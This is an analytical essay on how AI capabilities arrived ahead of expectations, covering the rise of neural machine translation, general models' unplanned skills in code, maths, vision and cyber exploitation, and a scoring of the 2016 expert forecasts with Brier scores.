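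### Neural translation, 2013 to 2016

By 2013, statistical translation was the established method among machine translation specialists. They had a standard textbook, shared software called Moses, and a yearly contest called WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006.

Kyunghyun Cho was one of the neural-network researchers in Montreal who challenged it. In a 2017 talk reported by the trade news site Slator, he recalled that when his team started looking into neural translation in 2013 and 2014, machine-translation researchers and industry insiders were convinced it would not work. They had reason to doubt it, because attempts in the 1980s and mid-1990s had failed. Cho gave this account after his approach had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how widely specialists shared the doubt.

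Specialists were at least willing to use neural networks as a component. *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, won a best-paper award at the main computational linguistics conference in 2014. They had added a network's score to those an existing system already used, and gained 3 BLEU points on Arabic–English. Deep networks had also entered speech recognition as a component, replacing one part of the existing system, but in translation the newcomers replaced the whole system at once.

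Their design uses two networks trained together. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into a list of numbers. The decoder starts from this list and writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it estimates the probability of every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written. This design replaces IBM's separate language and translation models, as well as the phrase table. Speech researchers soon adopted it for end-to-end recognition, with a recording in place of the source sentence.

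Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, had moved to Google by 2014. That year, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, he, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le combined five neural translation systems and scored 34.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation. A phrase-based system scored 33.3, although the best result on that test was then 37.0. Reversing the word order of the source sentences raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the first words of the source right before the first words of the translation.

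Like the sceptics, the three researchers were, by their own account, initially convinced that their network would fail on long sentences, because its memory was limited and others had reported poor results with a similar model. They built it anyway and were surprised that it translated long sentences well.

In Montreal, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio had a different solution for long sentences. The encoder in the basic design compresses every sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), they kept a separate list for each source word. Before writing each word, the decoder gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses the weighted average of the lists. Before writing "house", for example, it might give "maison" a weight of 0.8, "bleue" 0.15 and "la"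 0.05. This mechanism is called attention. The decoder learns to assign the weights during training, without anyone marking which words correspond.

Attention raised the network's English–French score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, which had also learned from additional French text, scored 33.3. Much of the remaining gap came from words missing from the network's vocabulary of 30,000. On sentences without such words, the network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6.

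Translation specialists closed that gap. Rico Sennrich and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh split rare words into frequent fragments, so that the system could build words it had never seen. It could copy the surname "Elabdellaoui", for example, as "E", "lab", "d", "ell", "a" and "oui". They also machine-translated ordinary target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. In the human evaluation at WMT 2016, Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered, among systems restricted to the contest's own data. Edinburgh had been a centre of statistical translation and the home of Moses, but its specialists won with a two-year-old method from outside their field.

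Luisa Bentivogli and three colleagues studied English–German translations of TED talks to see what had improved. Slator reports that they compared one neural system with three phrase-based ones and found that the neural system's output needed 26 percent less correction. The neural system misplaced 70 percent fewer verbs, which German often puts at the end of a clause, but made only 17 percent fewer word-choice errors. Its quality also fell faster as sentences got longer.

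Researchers' interest shifted just as quickly. Slator counted titles on the server where many computer scientists post their papers. In 2016, 63 titles contained "neural machine translation" and 11 contained "statistical machine translation". In the previous two years, the counts were 18 and 22. The server was probably more popular with neural-network researchers than with translation specialists, and Cho's name was on 14 of the neural papers. The figures are therefore better evidence of how fast the new method grew than of how many specialists had given up the old one.

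### Google's system and its critics

In September 2016 Google began using a neural system for all its Chinese–English translation, about 18 million translations a day. Sennrich told Slator that the system built heavily on other groups' recent work and did not outperform it. On a 2014 English–German test, Google reported a BLEU score of 26.3, while Edinburgh's contest entry scored 26.6. Google's contribution was mainly scale and speed. It trained the network on graphics processors and ran it on its own chips, which were made for neural networks.

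Google's paper was subtitled *Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation*. People who knew both languages rated translations from 0 to 6. For English–Spanish, the old phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Google divided the neural system's improvement by the gap between the old system and human translators, which gives (5.43 − 4.89) / (5.50 − 4.89), or nearly 90 percent. The same calculation for Chinese–English gives about 60 percent. Google published such figures as reductions in translation errors.

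Kirti Vashee, an independent consultant, complained to Slator that Google had turned gains of 10 percent in BLEU into "55% to 85% improvements". Mike Schuster, one of the paper's lead authors, answered that BLEU and side-by-side ratings are different measures. He was right, but "error reduction" is still a generous name for the ratio, because nobody counted errors and a small gain closes most of the gap when the old system is already close to the human score.

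The better objection was that the test used 500 fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia, each without its context. In 2018 Microsoft claimed to have reached human quality on Chinese–English news. Samuel Läubli, Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed professional translators the same translations. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents.

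Vashee also proposed waiting for a BLEU score of 70 to 90 before calling machine translation nearly indistinguishable from human work. A second human translation would usually fail that test, because BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Daniel Marcu, a translation researcher and founder of a translation company, made a better forecast. He told Slator that neural systems would probably soon make statistical ones obsolete. He based this on speech and image recognition, where neural networks had halved error rates within a few years.

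### The six challenges of 2017

Philipp Koehn helped invent phrase-based translation and wrote the field's textbook. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) accepted that neural translation was the most promising method and measured where it still fell short of phrase-based translation.

| Challenge | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar kinds of text | Trained on medical text and tested on law: neural 3.9 BLEU, statistical 10.2 |
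| Little training data | With about 0.4 million words: neural 1.6, statistical 16.4. With 386 million: neural 31.1, statistical 30.4 at best |
| Rare words | Words absent from the training data: neural 60.1% correct, statistical 53.2%. Rare verbs remained hard |
| Long sentences | Statistical system better from about 60 word fragments upwards |
| Matching of words | Attention agreed with a standard alignment program on 72 to 78% of words in most language directions, but on 15% for German–English |
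| Search | Considering more candidate translations eventually made the result worse |

The neural systems' errors were also more dangerous, because the output could be fluent but have little to do with the source. Koehn and Knowles gave the German for "Look around you" to a neural system trained only on translations of the Koran, and it wrote "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which a reader can at least see is wrong.

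Sentence length is no longer an obstacle. Google researchers published the transformer in the same month as the six challenges, and they designed it as a translation system. It lets every word draw directly on every other, however far apart they are. It scored 28.4 BLEU on the 2014 English–German test, two points more than Google's system from the year before. WMT now gives participants whole documents, divided into segments that average around 100 words.

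Neural systems did poorly with little data partly because of their settings. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Sennrich and Biao Zhang chose the network size and training options specifically for small datasets. Their neural system overtook the statistical one with far less text than Koehn and Knowles had thought necessary. Training models on many languages at once helped further. Cho reported in 2017 that such models apply what they learn from well-documented languages to others.

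Researchers bypassed two of the challenges, word alignment and search, without solving them. Hardly anyone now needs the attention mechanism to show which word translates which. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that the network gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of their test sentences. Narrow searches had worked because they missed these empty translations.

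Text unlike the training data is still a problem, though a smaller one, because training on much of the web leaves fewer kinds of text unfamiliar. Koehn and Knowles also named a seventh challenge, which they did not measure. Nobody could tell from a network's weights why it produced a particular word, and that remains largely true.

The list was a good description of what specialists would work on, but it gave no hint of the next change. Neither did the plans Cho outlined in 2017, which were to work on languages with little or no parallel text and to handle Chinese, Japanese and Korean better. Asked about the biggest challenge, he said that knowing what he was working on "probably won't tell you or anybody how the next disruption is going to happen".

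### Translation by general language models

In February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues, including Sutskever, described it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They had not trained it to translate. To test whether it could, they gave it several sentences, each followed by an equals sign and a translation. Then they added a new sentence and an equals sign, and let the model continue.

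GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU translating from French to English. The best system that had learned without parallel texts scored 33.5, so the result had no practical value. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. The French–English result still surprised the team, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. They found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on translation without parallel texts had typically used. Some of it was accidental bilingual text, such as English articles quoting a French phrase with its translation.

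The asymmetry between the two directions makes sense because the model's training data contained an enormous amount of English and very little French. The model could therefore produce good English from a rough interpretation of the French. In IBM's terms, it had an excellent language model, P(e), but a poor translation model.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was about a hundred times larger, and about 7 percent of the words in its training data were not English. In 2020, with a few examples in its input, it scored 39.2 translating from French to English. A forecaster who had seen both results could have expected general models to become serious translation systems, but from GPT-2's score alone that would have been a bold guess.

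In the title of their 2023 report, the WMT organisers described large language models as "here but not quite there yet". They subtitled the 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), "the LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet". That year Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs.

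*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Of these, 36 were entries and the rest were language models and online services. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, beating the other systems in 14 language pairs. Most of the contestants had also built on large language models, usually by training them further on translations. The specialists had therefore changed their method again, and now specialise in adapting general models.

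This method came partly from translation research. The transformer was developed there, and attention came from Bahdanau's work on the same task. The training on broad text and the money to do it at that scale came from outside the field.

### Machines against human translations

WMT's human judges also rate human translations, without knowing which they are. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the human translations' ranks from the contests where professional annotators marked and classified individual errors. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none came first in any of the three pairs. The human translation was second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and two English–German human translations came sixth and ninth of 19. In 2025, the human translation was among the winners, which were statistically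 indistinguishable from each other, in six of 15 pairs.

These ranks are weaker evidence about the best human translators than they seem, because the contest's human translations are commissioned and vary in quality. A low rank for the human version may be due to careless translation as much as to good machines. In the 2023 Chinese–English contest, well before machines were generally ahead, the human version came twelfth of 16. Kim and colleagues found that between 19 and 87 percent of the human segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

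For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to translate by correcting machine output, and planned to omit human translations for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to grade that year's entries. Corrected machine translations ranked best on average, while human translations made from scratch ranked in the middle. Correcting a draft may work better than starting from scratch, or the grader may favor translations that stay close to the source. The ranking includes no human judgments, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

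In one of the contest's largest changes in 2026, the organisers planned to have people judge every entry instead of dropping the weak ones on automatic scores. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the published data cover 48 systems and 102,060 annotated items. Annotators marked 561,481 errors, about five and a half per item, and classed almost half of them as major. The count includes weak systems as well as strong ones, so it does not measure how often the best system fails.

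### What remains hard

The organisers deliberately made the 2025 test harder. They used a program to estimate, from the source text alone, how difficult each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest. Speech was the most difficult material, probably because entrants received automatic transcripts with recognition errors, though they could use the original recordings instead.

Literary texts came out as the easiest to translate, but the organisers had too little literary material to select the hardest, as they did for news, speech and social media. The English literary test consisted of two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The result looks like a surprise in the order of difficulty, since literature has long been the standard example of what machines can't translate, but it isn't enough to conclude that novels are easier than news.

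The best systems of 2025 still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms, and gender choice and agreement in some languages. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a report from the 2026 contest whose title suggests that specialist terms are harder to find than to use.

Omissions and additions are harder for a reader to notice than awkward wording. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's translation team examined 5,000 of its previous model's translations of real-world material and found at least one inaccuracy in 56 percent and something missing or added in 21 percent. The team reports that its new model reduces the share with omissions or additions by 74 percent, but this is the developer's own figure.

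The same team compared current systems on languages with much and with little text available. Two language models graded the translations from 0 to 100:

| System | 33 languages, to and from English | 64 languages with less data, to and from English | WMT 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (general) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version (translation) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 |
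| Microsoft Translator (translation) | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |

On these figures, the general models score almost as well on the 64 less documented languages as on the other group, whereas Microsoft's translation service scores almost ten points lower. The test sentences for both groups have been public since 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data. All four systems score lower on the newer WMT test.

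Automatic grading also has known faults. In 2025 the system that ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of Tencent's two graders and also received the highest average score in the comparison. A different grader put Claude Opus 5.5 first. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92 points by one method and 72 by the other, so its quality in these languages is uncertain.

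Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. When Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same translations, they agreed with a panel of experts about which of two translations was better only 55 percent of the time on average.

The table omits the languages with the least text. In 2026 WMT added Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian, but Tencent left all three out of its comparison. Entrants tried various ways to make up for the lack of data. One team gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. A system for Northern Sámi and English combined existing dictionaries and translation rules, as did the systems that IBM's speech researchers had set out to replace.

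## Case histories: abilities that general models were not trained for

GPT-2 learned crude French by accident. Larger general models have since shown more useful abilities, including programming, mathematics, image analysis and computer security, which their developers describe as similarly unplanned.

Sceptics object that "not trained for" is imprecise. The training data may have contained many examples of a task even though nobody chose it as a goal. Developers may also notice a weak ability and then train the model to strengthen it, in which case the later result was planned. Since companies rarely publish their training data, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of what a model was trained to do.

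### Programming

OpenAI built GPT-3 to continue text, but its researchers found that it could also write simple Python functions from docstrings, which are short English descriptions of what a function should do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) calls this ability rudimentary, but exciting because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". GPT-3 did learn from web pages, though, and some web pages contain code. The paper traces the programming ability of language models to the code in their training data.

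The team measured this ability with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, where many programmers share their work, already held solutions to most published exercises. Software ran each generated program on about eight tests and counted it as correct only if it passed them all. BLEU would have been a poor measure because wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

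| System | Code in its training data | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, 12 billion weights | Whatever the web pages contained | 0% |
| Tabnine, a leading code-completion tool | Specialised in code | 2.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 8% of its data came from GitHub | 11.4% |
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 159 gigabytes of Python | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion weights | The same, plus correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

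GPT-3's ability to write code, which it was not specifically trained to do, was therefore very weak. The full GPT-3 has more than ten times as many weights as the model in the table and may have done somewhat better, but the amount of code in the training data clearly mattered more than size. A version of Codex with 300 million weights solved 13.2 percent of the problems, more than GPT-J, which has twenty times as many weights.

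Codex did much better when it could try repeatedly. The team generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that were correct. The chance that a random selection of k programs contains at least one correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one program in five is correct, for example, six of the ten possible pairs lack it, so two attempts succeed with a probability of 40 percent. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2 percent. A user can only profit from this by having tests that pick out the correct program.

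OpenAI collected the code for Codex in May 2020, a month before it released GPT-3. The period when programming was only a by-product of general training must therefore have been short, unless the company was already planning a programming model for other reasons.

The team expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3's weights, because GPT-3 already handled English well. Codex did learn faster that way, but to the team's surprise it ended up no better than a model trained on the code from scratch. The finished system's skill came from the code, and GPT-3 mainly gave the team reason to think the attempt was worthwhile.

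Codex was still a surprise for program synthesis, the field that has tried to generate programs automatically since the 1960s, because it came from outside the field. The method and the people came from language modelling, and within about a year those people had a system that solved eleven times as many problems as the specialised tool it was compared with.

### What language researchers saw

GPT-3 and its successors had a greater effect on natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about it. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the tasks his recent doctoral students had written their dissertations about. It seemed he could reproduce in a month work that had taken a student five years, and he describes a "career-existential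 crisis". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave the model logic questions to try to show his group that it had only memorised text. After several attempts, he had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At one of the field's main conferences a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last.

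Several of those interviewed had underestimated the transformer. In 2017 Thomas McCoy's research team decided that it was "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, of the University of Texas, thought it was the wrong model for language and still does, but he had not realised that a wrong model trained on a lot of data "could do amazing things".

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, was better placed to see what was coming because he checked the results that teams submitted to a popular set of benchmarks. He noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without new breakthroughs. According to Bowman, academic researchers regarded the people in industry who worked on scale as outsiders, and the two groups did not talk much.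 As in translation, outsiders mainly contributed money and the willingness to spend it on scale.

Some researchers in the field don't think outsiders overturned it. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen points out that since 2013 the field had been training models on large amounts of text in the hope that this would help with other tasks. She doesn't believe anyone has solved language. Emily Bender of the University of Washington considers chatbots a dead end.

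Like Cho's recollections of the doubts about neural translation, these memories are weak evidence of what specialists would have predicted at the time. The fact that researchers abandoned some topics also doesn't show that the models had solved them. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, found that only about two thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was good, and researchers also leave topics when attention and funding move elsewhere.

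ChatGPT is another case in which developers trained for an ability after it had appeared in a general model. Tal Linzen of New York University says that five or ten years earlier, he would never have expected to be able to simply type an instruction into a language model and have it comply. GPT-3 did this unevenly, and OpenAI then trained its successors specifically to follow instructions.

### Olympiad mathematics

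In late 2023, Choi also showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. Less than two years later, general models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students must write full proofs for six problems.

In 2024 the leading approach to mathematical proof was specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that software can check step by step. A neural network proposed steps and Lean rejected the invalid ones, which provided a reliable training signal without human graders. The system learned by attempting many millions of problems and reinforcing the choices that led to valid proofs, much as the company's earlier programs had learned chess and Go by playing against themselves.

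AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. But people first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language for writing proofs. Some solutions also took up to three days of computing, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither program could do anything outside mathematics.

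In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models read the problems in English, answered in ordinary prose and kept to the students' time limit. Each solved five problems and failed on the sixth. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's.

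The general models had not learned mathematics as a by-product, however. Google and OpenAI had both been working on mathematical reasoning for years. Google said that it had trained its model on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, given it access to a collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach olympiad problems. OpenAI said that it had used general methods instead of ones specific to the task, but it did not publish its training data. The method was unexpected, since in 2024 it was reasonable to think that a system needed formal checking to produce long proofs without errors.

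The models available to the public at the time could not do the same. When the MathArena project at ETH Zurich tested them on that year's problems, the best one earned about 31 percent of the points, too few for a bronze medal. The company Harmonic also reported a gold-level result in 2025 using the formal route, with proofs written in Lean. Anyone can check such proofs by running the software, whereas a prose proof still needs a competent reader.

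General models have improved quickly since. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the model's score on the 2026 American national olympiad as 97.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 42.3 percent. Both figures are Anthropic's own.

### Video and image generators as vision systems

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates short videos from a text description and an optional starting picture. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), who worked at the same company, asked in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* whether it could also analyse pictures. They reasoned that because language models had acquired many skills from predicting web text, a model that predicts web video might acquire general skills in vision.

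The researchers turned each task into an animation. To detect edges, they gave Veo a photograph as the first frame and asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines while everything else fades away. They scored the result against outlines drawn by people. On 50 photographs, Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

Veo 3 was tested on segmentation, which means marking out each object in a picture, by prompting it to cover every object with a flat colour. The score is the area shared by the model's shape and the correct shape, divided by the total area the two shapes cover. Veo 3 averaged 0.74 on 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects. It did worse than SAM 2, a system built for segmentation.

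These scores are flattering because the team made ten videos per picture and counted only the best one. In segmentation, they also chose the best frame. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't make these choices. Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better prompt might raise them. That may be true of what the model can do, but an ordinary user would usually get worse results.

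The team analysed 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, they made only a rough check, using twelve videos per task and judging success themselves. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 found a valid path through small mazes 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. But Veo 3 did worse than guessing when it had to infer from an example that a shape should be rotated or mirrored.

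According to the team, Veo's developers did not explicitly train it for any of the classic image-analysis tasks except removing noise, which is how such generators produce video. There are two reasons to interpret the results cautiously. First, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the team thinks the language model probably solved some of the puzzles, such as Sudoku. The team did find that a strong language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. Second, Veo's training videos may have contained something close to the tasks. Its segmentation score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the background was green instead of white, which the team suggests is because green screens are so common in video production.

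*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) points out another limitation of the Veo study, which did not test geometry, such as how far away things are. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested geometry in models that generate still images. They gave seven such generators and several specialised systems the same 500 pictures from each of eleven public benchmarks.

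| Task | Best general generator | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an object described indirectly (overlap in %) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Mark objects in paintings (overlap in %) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Mark objects in manga comics (overlap in %) | 55.9 | 18.0 |
| Mark a described object in ordinary photographs (overlap in %) | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Estimate distances indoors (error in %, lower is better) | 11.2, or 5.6 for a model trained on such examples | 4.5 |
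| Count objects (average miss, lower is better) | 7.3 | 16.7 |

The specialised systems were better on ordinary photographs, including those of rooms, and they were far faster. One of them estimated the distances in 828 pictures a minute, while a generator running on the same kind of chip processed one or two. The generators did better on unusual pictures and on descriptions that take some thought to interpret. In counting, unfamiliar kinds of object apparently made the specialised system less accurate. Language models that can read images counted better than either group, and the best of them was off by 4.4 on average.

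The comics are the best evidence that developers did not train for some of this ability. Di and colleagues argue that pictures of comics with every object marked must be a tiny part of any plausible training data, so it is hard to attribute the generators' large lead to practice on the task. They can't rule out such practice, because Google, which makes the two best generators, does not disclose what they were trained on.

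Qwen-Edit, an openly available image editor, was a clear counterexample in the same study. It estimated distances almost as well as the specialised systems indoors and better than them in outdoor driving scenes, but its developers' technical report mentions examples of this task in the training data. Without that report, its distance estimation would have looked like the study's most impressive example of an ability a model was not trained for.

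Skill at making images does not automatically bring the ability either. Four of the seven generators could not follow an instruction to count objects by putting a red dot on each one. None of them could reliably work out which way each surface in a scene was facing, though some produced maps that looked plausible at a glance.

Developers have already begun to target these skills. Early in 2026 Google researchers trained an image generator further on vision tasks and called the result Vision Banana. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) describes the same step for an openly available video generator, trained mostly on artificial scenes. Its average error in estimating distances fell from 12.2 to 9.3 percent with a model about ten times larger, and to 7.1 percent with more training data. As with Codex, developers could tell from a weak, unplanned ability where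 a modest amount of extra training would help.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company gave it only to selected organisations at first, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

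Anthropic explains these skills as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model works through a long task on its own. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic's explanation could still be true if the training material included some security exercises.

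Programming and security are closely related skills, so a model could learn one from the other even if it had no training specifically in security. A model that learns to write and repair software has to notice mistakes, and most security flaws are mistakes of a particular kind. Much public writing about software also discusses security flaws. Skill in security is therefore a less surprising result of a model's training than GPT-2's ability to translate French.

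The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In its shorter exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any expert-level exercise of this kind before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them.

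The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, from first exploration to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole sequence, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both were still making progress when they reached the institute's computation limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

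Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment. Both simulations were also easier than a real target, because nobody was defending the networks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

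Other tests show a larger gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new benchmarks made mainly by university researchers. Both use known software flaws that developers have since repaired. On the first, Mythos Preview reached the highest of five levels for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model reached that level for any flaw under the same conditions. On the second, it succeeded with 157 of 898 flaws, and Opus 4.6 with 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the makers of the first verified its results from the full records, so those results deserve more trust than an ordinary company announcement.

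Mythos Preview's cyber skills continued an expected trend, but the size of the improvement was harder to foresee. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a marked step up in February 2026. Anthropic had itself helped to build a test of one such skill in 2025, so it probably expected the ability. But when Mythos Preview came out, according to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for developing attacks was difficult enough to measure it. A forecaster who relied on the existing benchmarks would have seen scores near the maximum and learned little about how much further the model's abilities went.

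Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked for effects outside the laboratory by counting the serious flaws that 21 well-known organisations made public. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Some of this increase must come from more searching, because Anthropic had given its partners free use of Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and other companies' models were improving too. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. That fits with a model that has learned what human experts know and can apply it to far more code than they have time to read.

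The outside tests confirm how capable Mythos Preview is, but not where its skills came from. To find that out, someone would have to train a second model in the same way but leave out everything about security, then compare the two. Only a few companies could afford to do this at such a scale, and none has published such a comparison.

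## Surveys and tournaments: what was forecast and what came

In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Since then, other researchers and professional forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, olympiad medals and company revenue for specific dates. Many of those dates have passed, so we can now check how often the forecasters were wrong, and in which direction.

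### The Brier score

The Brier score is a measure of accuracy for forecasts that state a probability. For each event, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 90 percent chance that a program could win the World Series of Poker within five and a half years. That happened, so the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. They put the chance of a program writing simple, readable Python code between 10 and 50 percent, which the scorer rounded down to 10. That also happened, so the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The two penalties average 0.41. Answering 50 percent both times would have averaged 0.25, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

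A single Brier score combines errors about the pace of progress with errors about its order, but altering the forecasts and scoring them again can separate the two. If moving every date later improves the score, the forecasters expected progress too soon. If swapping the dates between tasks barely worsens the score, they had little idea which task would come first.

### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with three other researchers, and 352 people responded. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent saw four of the tasks, chosen at random, so each task got at most about 44 answers. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, do it within a year.

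Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while others gave the probability for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The wording affected their answers. The median researcher in the first group thought a top-forty song written by AI had a 50 percent chance within 10 years, but the median probability in the second group for the same period was 27.5 percent.

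Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the first group's answers. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities had implied about nine. He then altered the forecasts to see how the results would change.

| Forecasts scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
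| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks, once | 0.31 |

Shifting all the dates earlier or later made the score worse, so on average the researchers had the pace about right. This holds only for the first wording, and the second usually produced later dates.

The shuffled score suggests that the researchers also had some skill at predicting the order of the tasks, but it comes from a single random shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles, calculated from Levermore's table, is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the researchers did. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, which also adds up to nine tasks, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's rounding makes the researchers look worse in these comparisons,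 so they may well have had some skill, but the scores are weak evidence of it.

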